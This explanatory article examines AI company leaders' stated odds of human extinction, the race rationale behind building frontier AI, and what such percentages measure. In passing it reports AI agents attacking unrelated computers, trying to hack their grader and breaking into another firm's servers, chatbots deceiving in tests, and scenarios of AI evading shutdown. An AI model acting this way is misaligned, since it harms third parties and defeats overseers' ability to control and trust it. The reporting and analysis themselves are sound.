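# AI company leaders who state the odds of human extinction while building frontier AI

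## Why leaders who build advanced AI also warn that it may kill everyone

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or end humanity. Some have put the chance at between 10 and 25 percent. All four companies continue to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the ones developers are training to surpass them.

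For years, such figures were known mostly to people in the field. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that an online panic broke out in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction. A resignation post by an Anthropic researcher triggered the panic, and it had drawn 164.8 million views by the time Tom's Guide published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Axios compared hearing the figures as an outsider to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

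Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that pacing AI development did not mean stopping, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). On 23 September both men urged world leaders to work together on governing AI, warning that it could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026).

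The worry is much older than the companies. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, gave a similar warning less than a decade later.

### Who the leaders are

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg helped found DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis has led it ever since, including after Google, now part of Alphabet, bought it in 2014, and Legg is still one of its senior scientists. Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk and others, and became its chief executive. Musk at one point proposed to take control of OpenAI himself (Hagy, 2023). After leaving, he started a rival, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with the colleagues who co-founded Anthropic with him.

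Dario Amodei gave his reason in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. His group had concluded that AI systems would keep improving as developers spent more on computation and data. They thought the results would matter for the economy and national security, so somebody had to "get it right". They did not feel that OpenAI's leadership was taking this seriously.

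### What p(doom) stands for

People in the AI field call an estimate of the danger p(doom), where p stands for probability. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which humanity survives but no longer controls its own society. A stated estimate is a p(doom) that someone has given publicly.

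Nobody has a scientific method for calculating the odds that AI will cause human extinction. Published guesses range from far below the chance of nuclear war to 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who has given his own estimate, told CNN that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess".

The leaders base their guesses on two broad routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people turn a capable system into a weapon. Amodei's example at the Council on Foreign Relations was a model that lets an unskilled person do what today takes a doctorate in virology. If developers failed to block such help, he said, the number of people able to do highly destructive things could rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. Misuse also includes cyberattacks on power, water or hospitals.

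The other route is loss of control. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. In Amodei's phrase, "we grow them more than we build them". Developers cannot prove in advance how a system will behave. A capable enough system pursuing a goal its makers never intended might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down, even if it had no hatred of people. The danger grows if AI systems take over designing their successors, because each generation could then arrive faster than humans can examine it.

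An incident in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence for this second route. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task during a test, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Hassabis called such incidents early warning shots in Dublin in October, though Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that he cautioned that current systems are not yet capable of the worst. Critics object that extinction scenarios rest on very large assumptions about future capabilities and draw attention away from harms already under way, such as scams and lost jobs.

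### The race rationale

Leaders who warn that advanced AI may kill everyone have given much the same reason for building it since before OpenAI existed. They argue that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better that more careful people build it first. The steps below set out this argument, the race rationale, in the leaders' own words where available.

1. Humanity will build advanced AI whatever any one company decides. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop it, and that the answer was "almost definitely not"; Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Amodei, in an essay of January 2026 that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, called the coming passage "both turbulent and inevitable".
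2. If careful people stay out, someone worse will get there first. For Altman in 2015 the someone was Google. Musk wrote in 2016 that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to emails quoted by Tom's Hardware (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks). For Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, it is authoritarian powers.
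3. A careful company at the frontier will build more safely than its rivals and can pull them along. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". His main exhibit is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. He says that the other companies adopted policies of their own within months.
4. A company that slows down alone loses this influence, and the technology arrives anyway. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, describe the choice as one between falling behind and losing control.
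5. Staying out has a cost of its own. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later.

These leaders conclude that careful people should build frontier AI and accept the risk. The researcher who resigned in September put Anthropic's version more bluntly, saying that people at the company believe no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the ..." (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

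This argument shows how a leader can state a frightening estimate and keep building without contradicting himself. His estimate covers the whole risk from AI, whoever causes it, but his decision depends on marginal risk, which is how much his company's participation changes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with his company in the race and 23 percent without it. His participation then lowers the risk by three points. If the chance without his company were 15 percent, his participation would add five points, and his public estimate of 20 percent would still be correct. To justify joining the race, he therefore also needs an estimate of the risk without his company.

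The second premise also has an awkward history. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Five years later Amodei left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and he co-founded Anthropic. Musk later founded xAI. The founders can't all have been right about which of them was the careful one, and every new company gave the existing ones another rival to cite. Amodei, who runs one of the two companies he is comparing, describes the years since he left OpenAI as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI.

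His September essay challenges the fourth premise, because if rivals can agree to go slower, a careful company doesn't have to choose between racing and irrelevance. He now argues that the companies should slow down together. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside each laboratory and granting an antitrust waiver so that firms in democratic countries can agree on limits to the rate of progress, then trying to coordinate with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

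Amodei told the CFR audience in 2025 that with the United States and China racing for so much economic and military value, it was "hard to imagine them slowing down significantly". He still wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*, so he is asking for slower development and a wider lead at the same time. The New Indian Express examines that combination using a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The newspaper places Amodei's essay in the last case.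 In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. If the model is roughly right, convincing a rival that the danger is real does more to bring about a joint pause than staying ahead does.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the industry should not be the one to regulate its own speed.

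### Dirty hands

Even if the race rationale is sound and building frontier AI is better than standing aside, exposing everyone alive to a chance of death without asking them may still wrong them. Philosophers discuss such cases as problems of "dirty hands", in which someone does wrong in order to do what is, all things considered, right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the tradition back to Machiavelli and credits its current prominence to the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who adapted the phrase from the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

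In one of the two cases in *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) describes a decent candidate who ought to win an election. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who wants control of school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. Some of his supporters back him precisely because they think he would refuse, and he wonders whether he is tempted by the good of the campaign or by his own ambition. Walzer thinks we should want him to make the deal if enough depends on the election, and that we should want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. Afterwards, in Walzer's view, he will rightly believe himself guilty.

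In Walzer's other, harsher case, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war for which he bears no responsibility. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds it under terrorist attack. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city, set to go off within 24 hours. He gives the order, although he believes torture is always wrong and said so angrily in his campaign. Walzer argues that the politician made the choice he had to make and also committed a moral crime, and that he can show he is still a good man only by being willing to acknowledge and bear his guilt.

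A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, will say that if the order was right, there is nothing to be guilty of. Walzer replies that people who break a moral rule for good reasons still talk as though the rule applies. They offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse admits fault.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. In Walzer's example, someone else planted the bombs in the city, whereas a frontier company is helping to build the thing it warns about. The two cases are alike only to the extent that others really would build it anyway. Walzer also thought the problem was sharpest in politics, because politicians claim to act in our name, rule over us and use violence, though he allowed that people can dirty their hands in private life too. People dispute whether company executives, whom the public did not elect, can face this problem at all.

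### Three readings of the warnings

An avowal is a person's public admission that what they are doing is dangerous or wrong. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman saying it would be "very bad" if AI companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four. This comes close to an avowal because he was running OpenAI during those last four years.

Some observers think the warnings express a real sense of wrongdoing. In their view, the leaders resemble the politician Michael Walzer describes, who does what he thinks he must and admits that it is wrong.

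Others see the warnings as responsibility laundering, a way for leaders to make their own responsibility seem to belong to someone else or to no one. A leader who calls the race inevitable or urges governments to step in may leave his audience feeling that the outcome depends on historical forces or legislators.

A leader's warning could also be used as evidence against them. The charge would be recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk, and someone who has put a percentage on a danger cannot easily claim not to have known about it.

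Whichever reading is right, people who have talked about a one-in-ten chance of extinction at work for years may have grown so used to it that they no longer weigh it as a stranger does on first hearing it. The people who have talked about it longest also decide what the companies build next.

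## What the leaders have said since 2014

Elon Musk began warning publicly about AI in 2014, a year before he helped to found OpenAI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who head the other three companies, signed a joint statement about extinction in May 2023. Since then Musk and Amodei have given percentages for the danger, while Altman and Hassabis have mostly described it in words.

### Elon Musk

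On 2 August 2014, Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and tweeted that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he guessed "our biggest existential threat" was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, comparing this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but fails.

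Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) mentions that a year earlier Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company planning an artificial brain that could think like a person. Musk said he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". At MIT he also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, but he put no probability on the threat.

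Musk founded X.AI Corporation, a competitor to OpenAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) listed him among more than 1,100 people who had signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced AI. That spring he told the television host Tucker Carlson that AI had the potential for "civilization destruction" and that the probability, however small one thought it, was "non-trivial", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.

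Elon Musk introduced xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's website named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had organised the extinction statement two months before. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member who had co-founded a rival company, Inflection AI, told Fortune that he looked askance at "signing a six month pause while you're trying to accelerate your own effort".

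In November Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would "most likely" have a positive effect and create abundance. He then raised what he called the magic genie problem. If a genie can grant wishes, he said, "usually those stories don't end well" (Fortune, 2023). The genie story has the same plot as his demon story of 2014, but this time he told it after forecasting a good outcome.

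The first of Elon Musk's statements here to include a percentage came at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024. "It's most likely going to be great," he said, but there was a "sub chance, that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". He also predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and would match all humans combined about three years later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, noted that his company xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, after raising $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation earlier that year.

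In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Musk gave the same range as before, "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", and a time frame of five to ten years. He told Cruz to think of the glass as "80 to 90 per cent full" and said the likely result was extreme prosperity for all. Reilly, in *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, thought Cruz had missed the obvious question of how Musk could assign probabilities to the behaviour of something cleverer than all of humanity.

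Musk launched Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot, on 9 July 2025. The day before, its predecessor had attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI staff had been deleting posts since. At the launch Musk called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying". He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad (Hetzner (2025), *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). On a podcast in September 2026, Rai reports, Musk suggested that the big developers run their own safety tests on each other's models before release, looking for attempts to develop biological or nuclear weapons and for deliberate deception of humans.

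### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis and Shane Legg, as well as Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Geoffrey Hinton and Bill Gates also signed. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta had signed.

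It is unclear whether Musk signed. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) lists him as a signatory, but the Center does not display his name. It does display the names of two of his xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

Signing the statement committed nobody to much. It set no deadline and did not require anyone to stop anything, and someone who put the risk at 1 percent could agree with someone who put it at 50 percent that the risk deserved to be a priority. Musk had signed the March letter, which called for a pause, while he was setting up a company. Altman and Hassabis had not signed that letter, and Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Both signed the new statement, which did not call for a pause, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that at 22 words it hardly had more nuance.

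The statement matters for the later record because it names extinction. In 2023 people's worries about AI ranged from disinformation to lost jobs, and an executive could talk about "risk" without saying which he meant. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement, so after 30 May they could no longer claim to have meant only lesser dangers.

### Sam Altman

Altman was uneasy about AI before OpenAI existed, as his 2015 plan for its bylaws showed. He once said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin quotes the line without a date and takes it as at least partly a joke.

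On 12 January 2023, at a venture-capital event in San Francisco, Altman said the good case for AI was "so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person talking about it". The worst case, he said, was "lights-out for all of us". Bove (2023) reported the remark in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, published in the week Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Shin's version has "the bad case" instead of "the worst case", which makes it sound like one of two outcomes worth taking seriously, whereas a worst case may be remote. Shin also reports Altman saying that in the short term he was more worried about accidental misuse.

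Altman gave similar warnings over the next five months. In a blog post in February he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do so too. In May he told a Senate subcommittee: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." In June, a week after signing the extinction statement, he told an audience that he lost sleep over having launched ChatGPT. He also said in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public any time soon because, once it had developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that stock-market investors "would view very strangely".

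By February 2024 he sounded milder. In Axios's summary, he thought AI would probably be great but that we must be careful not to destroy humanity.

Altman's remarks were darker again in September 2026. At a G20 innovation summit in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, he told Axios that the next generation of models was "going to be sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that from now on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend). He also told Axios, "I don't want to go too doomer here", and said that everything had gone quite well so far, better than people expected. On stage he described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists", avoiding both blind optimism and doomerism.

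Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was less careful than Sam Altman to avoid the doomer label. He had just published a memo predicting AI agents that have no human owner and don't run in any single place where someone could switch them off.

About a week later, Jacob Coxon set off the public panic by resigning from Anthropic and accusing the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's editor-in-chief interviewed Altman on 11 September. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears, IPO timing in new Fortune interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. In 2023 he had ruled out a stock-market flotation in the near future, but by then OpenAI was planning one. He called the flotation "ill-timed", given the safety concerns, and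 said it would not happen until 2027.

On 23 September he and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations. Altman told the Security Council that AI could advance too fast for people to monitor it and step in when something goes wrong, and that one company, person or country might use powerful AI to impose its interests on everyone else. He had described nearly the same two dangers in his blog post of February 2023, but there the second came from an autocratic regime, and in 2026 he said it could also come from a company. He also said developers should not accept excessive risks to stay ahead of competitors.

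### Dario Amodei

Amodei's best-known estimate is 10 to 25 percent, which Axios reported in February 2024 as the chance that AI could destroy humanity. By then he had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic. If AI did not destroy humanity, he said, "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great".

Amodei gave a single figure on 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, asked him for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, before putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75. This was not necessarily an increase from his earlier range. Axios' *Amodei on AI* adds that he had given 25 percent before, and Fortune still attributed 10 to 25 percent to him a year later. The earlier range was also for the destruction of humanity rather than for things going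 very badly, which is one reason the figures can't be directly compared.

In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years, and that it would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million members more capable than any Nobel laureate. He thought a competent national security official would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever. Biology worried him most. He would bet against attacks coming the instant AI made them widely possible, but across millions of people and a few years he saw "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

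Axios, which saw the essay before publication, quotes no overall probability of catastrophe from it. Amodei said he was optimistic, provided that AI leaders and governments became more candid and took the threats more seriously. "Humanity needs to wake up," he wrote. He also ranked AI companies as a source of danger, behind authoritarian governments, and said this was somewhat awkward for him to say.

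In an essay that September, Amodei called for a slowdown and put the danger even sooner, warning that a swarm of misaligned agents might seize large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. He was still defending himself in November, when he replied at length on Twitter to critics who accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the reply in his weekly AI newsletter.

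### Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Google

Legg and Hassabis both signed the statement of May 2023. Hassabis has since said less about doom and more about institutions than the other three chief executives. In the summer of 2026 he published a proposal for how AI laboratories could work with Western governments on regulation. In July he spoke of a "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

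At the Dublin summit in October, he called the summer's hacking incidents early warning shots and said major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments did not improve their security. He did not say how likely such incidents were. He wanted the industry to adopt practices like those of the biological and nuclear sectors, and he wanted an international standards body that could assess and certify powerful systems.

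Ibrahim took a similar line that month when NDTV Profit asked her the title question of *Can AI Drive Humanity To Extinction?* "Are there risks in any technology? Yes," she said, then talked about research, outside evaluations and the need to discuss risks openly. Her answer was general enough to apply to other technologies, such as aeroplanes, although three years earlier she had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

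Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO and Hassabis's boss, was asked about p(doom) on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025. He said he was optimistic, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

### The statements in date order

The dates of two entries are less certain than the rest. Altman made his joke about the end of the world some time before June 2023, and Amodei may have given his range before Axios reported it.

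| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Figure or phrase | Event named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2014 | Musk | Twitter | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | None | Live Science |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk | MIT conference | "our biggest existential threat" | An existential threat | Live Science |
| 12 January 2023 | Altman | Venture-capital event | "lights-out for all of us" | The worst case for humanity | Bove |
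| Spring 2023 | Musk | Tucker Carlson interview | "non-trivial" | "civilization destruction" | Fox Business |
| May 2023 | Altman | Senate hearing | "it can go quite wrong" | None | Shin |
| 30 May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg | Joint statement | "a global priority" | Extinction | Center for AI Safety |
| Before June 2023 | Altman | Not known | "probably most likely" | The end of the world | Shin |
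| November 2023 | Musk | Talk with Rishi Sunak | "most likely" positive | Wishes that end badly | Fortune |
| February 2024 | Amodei | Reported by Axios | 10 to 25 percent | AI destroys humanity | Axios |
| October 2024 | Musk | Riyadh summit | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 2025 | Musk | Ted Cruz interview | 20 percent, "maybe 10", in five to ten years | Robots annihilate humanity | Reilly |
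| 2025 | Pichai | Lex Fridman podcast | "pretty high" | The p(doom) scenarios | Axios |
| July 2025 | Musk | Grok 4 launch | "Most likely" good | AI is bad for humanity | Axios |
| 17 September 2025 | Amodei | Axios conference | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "The Adolescence of Technology" | "a serious risk" | Biological attack with millions of casualties | Axios |
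| September 2026 | Altman | G20 innovation summit | "unknown waters" | None | Axios |
| September 2026 | Altman | UN Security Council | No figure | Loss of control; concentration of power | Rai |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Dublin summit | As early as 2027 | Major security incidents | Rai |

### Who gives a number

Musk and Amodei gave all the percentages in the table. Altman spoke of lights out for everyone without saying how likely it was, and Hassabis gave a year but no percentage. Leaders have a respectable reason not to give a percentage, since Hinton calls any such figure a wild guess, though even he told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

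Their employees have been more outspoken. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, tweeted in autumn 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wondered why the tweet had caused such a stir when AI insiders had been saying similar things for years, and suspected that its exclamation mark was the reason. Hubinger's figure is close to his chief executive's, which has no time limit.

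At Google DeepMind the contrast between staff and leader is sharper. Neel Nanda, a researcher there, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called his figure absurdly high. He was speaking in a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance at about half and compared it to tossing a coin. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the series, reports Palisade's caveat that the sample is not representative. Palisade found people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore don't show what DeepMind's staff think on average, but they do show that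 some people inside the company are willing to state a number in public, which Hassabis was not willing to do in his 2026 warnings.

Leaders who aren't worried also give odds. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the processors that frontier AI depends on. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. He thinks development should go as fast as possible. His zero is the most confident estimate anyone in the industry has offered, and it is at least as hard to justify as Amodei's 25 percent.

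### Figures that stayed flat

Musk put the odds at 10 to 20 percent in October 2024 and again in 2025, and Shontell attributed the same range to him in September 2026. Amodei put them at 10 to 25 percent in early 2024 and 25 percent in late 2025. Meanwhile the systems improved greatly. In July 2025 an xAI engineer noted that Grok 2 had been only a concept a year earlier. By January 2026 AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios. In late November Mowshowitz reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

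Progress in AI need not have raised the leaders' estimates of the odds of disaster by much, if they already expected it. An overall estimate is the chance that developers build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe once they have built it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader puts the first at 90 percent and the second at 20 percent. His estimate is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. Once developers build the system, the first number becomes 100 percent and his estimate rises by only two points, to 20 percent. Musk said in Riyadh that AI would match any human within a year or two, so progress that surprised other people was roughly what he had forecast.

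The second factor is different because it depends on whether people can control what they build, and there is new evidence about that. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study in which chatbots in fictional test scenarios resorted to deception and tried to steal corporate secrets. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such evidence ought to raise an estimate unless something else, such as better safety tools, lowers it by as much. Altman claims that the tools have improved. Musk and Amodei have not explained, in any of the statements above, what would change their figures.

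The ranges are also so wide that a leader's estimate could change and still fall within them. Someone who says 10 to 20 percent could double his private estimate without changing his public one, and Amodei's could rise by a factor of two and a half. Journalists make the estimates look more stable by reprinting old figures. Shontell restates both men's ranges as background in her article and does not indicate that she asked either of them again, so her sentence is not evidence of what they believed after the Hugging Face attack.

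In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, something he had called hard to imagine eighteen months earlier. If his risk estimate stayed at 25 percent throughout, something else changed his mind about how fast to go.

### When the tone changed

Musk's tone changed in 2023. In 2014 he spoke about demons, and in the spring of 2023 about the destruction of civilisation. He then launched xAI, and from November 2023 he generally began by predicting that AI would probably turn out well and put the danger second. Owning an AI company may have changed the order in which he said things, but it did not stop him from naming the worst outcome. He was already investing in AI when he gave the demon speech, and he gave his most alarming forecast, annihilation within five to ten years, when xAI was two years old.

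Altman's tone has changed more than once. His warnings were most vivid in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. By early 2024 he seemed calmer, though the only evidence for that is one sentence of summary by Axios. He was sober again by the first days of September 2026, before Coxon resigned, so he was not simply reacting to the panic. He also denied that the Hugging Face attack was the reason, telling Axios that he preferred to base the case for caution on how fast the models were improving rather than on one incident. That may be true, but he was under scrutiny over the attack at the time, and the speed of progress was a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than its own failure.

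Amodei and Hassabis have changed what they warn about more than their tone. In 2023 they signed a sentence about extinction that gave no timeframe. In 2026 Amodei warned of a botnet within a year and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Hassabis warned of major security incidents from 2027. That August, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of other organisations in an open letter warning that there might be only months to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. One of its examples was hospitals running outdated software.

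These later warnings concern smaller disasters than extinction, and people will be able to check them. It will be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether Amodei was right about the botnet, but there is no comparable date for checking his 25 percent estimate.

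## What the stated percentages measure

AI leaders often quote a percentage without saying which event they mean, by when it would happen, or what they assume will have happened first. A weather forecaster who says "25 percent" also has to say that she means rain, in a particular place, tomorrow. Without such details, comparing two people's figures doesn't show whether they agree, even when the figures are the same.

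### Which catastrophe

Extinction, strictly, means that nobody is left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions of people and still fall short of it. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors. Some speakers mean it this strictly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book against building superhuman AI, speaks of "literally everyone on the planet dying" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

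According to The Indian Express, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 that he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI systems, and that this could end in extinction. He gave no probability for extinction, which he presented as only one possible result of losing control.

Amodei gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Human extinction is one way that could happen, so his figure for extinction can't be above 25 percent and may be far below it. If, hypothetically, he thought extinction made up a fifth of that risk, his figure for it would be 5 percent.

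A stated p(doom) depends on what the speaker counts as doom. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated the podcast host Prakash Narayanan, who gave a 5 percent chance that every human body will be discarded for silicon by 2050 but put his p(doom) for 2050 at "literally zero". Someone who counts the end of all human bodies as doom would report the same beliefs as a p(doom) of at least 5 percent.

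### By when

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers the next decade, so it runs to 2036. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives that period correctly, but the summary points above it say "this decade", which leaves about four years. Coxon mentions the end of the decade in the same article without giving a percentage, and the summary seems to combine his deadline with Hubinger's number.

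If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about 1 percent a year, 3 percent over three years and 27 percent over thirty. The thirty-year figure is 1 − 0.9³, because humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the three decades.

Elon Musk told Ted Cruz the odds were 20 percent, or maybe 10, within five to ten years. By the same arithmetic, assuming a constant yearly rate, his answer could mean anything from 5 to 20 percent over five years, or from 10 to 36 percent over ten.

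Assuming a constant rate makes the figures easier to compare, but hardly anyone in the field believes the rate is constant. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low. He worries about much more capable successors, so most of the risk in his 10 percent estimate presumably falls in the years after they arrive.

Some estimates don't specify a period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50 percent is one of them. The odds of extinction within ten years can be lower than the odds of extinction at any time, so Irving's 50 percent and Hubinger's 10 percent could come from people who agree about the next decade. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a rough period but no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s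 human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### On what condition

One speaker says 25 percent, meaning the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superhuman AI. Another says 20 percent, meaning the chance of catastrophe overall. They sound as if they disagree. Suppose both think there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds it, and that only superhuman AI could cause the catastrophe. Then:

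P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if built) × P(built) = 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

The two speakers agree completely. The first left out the chance that nobody builds it, and the second included it.

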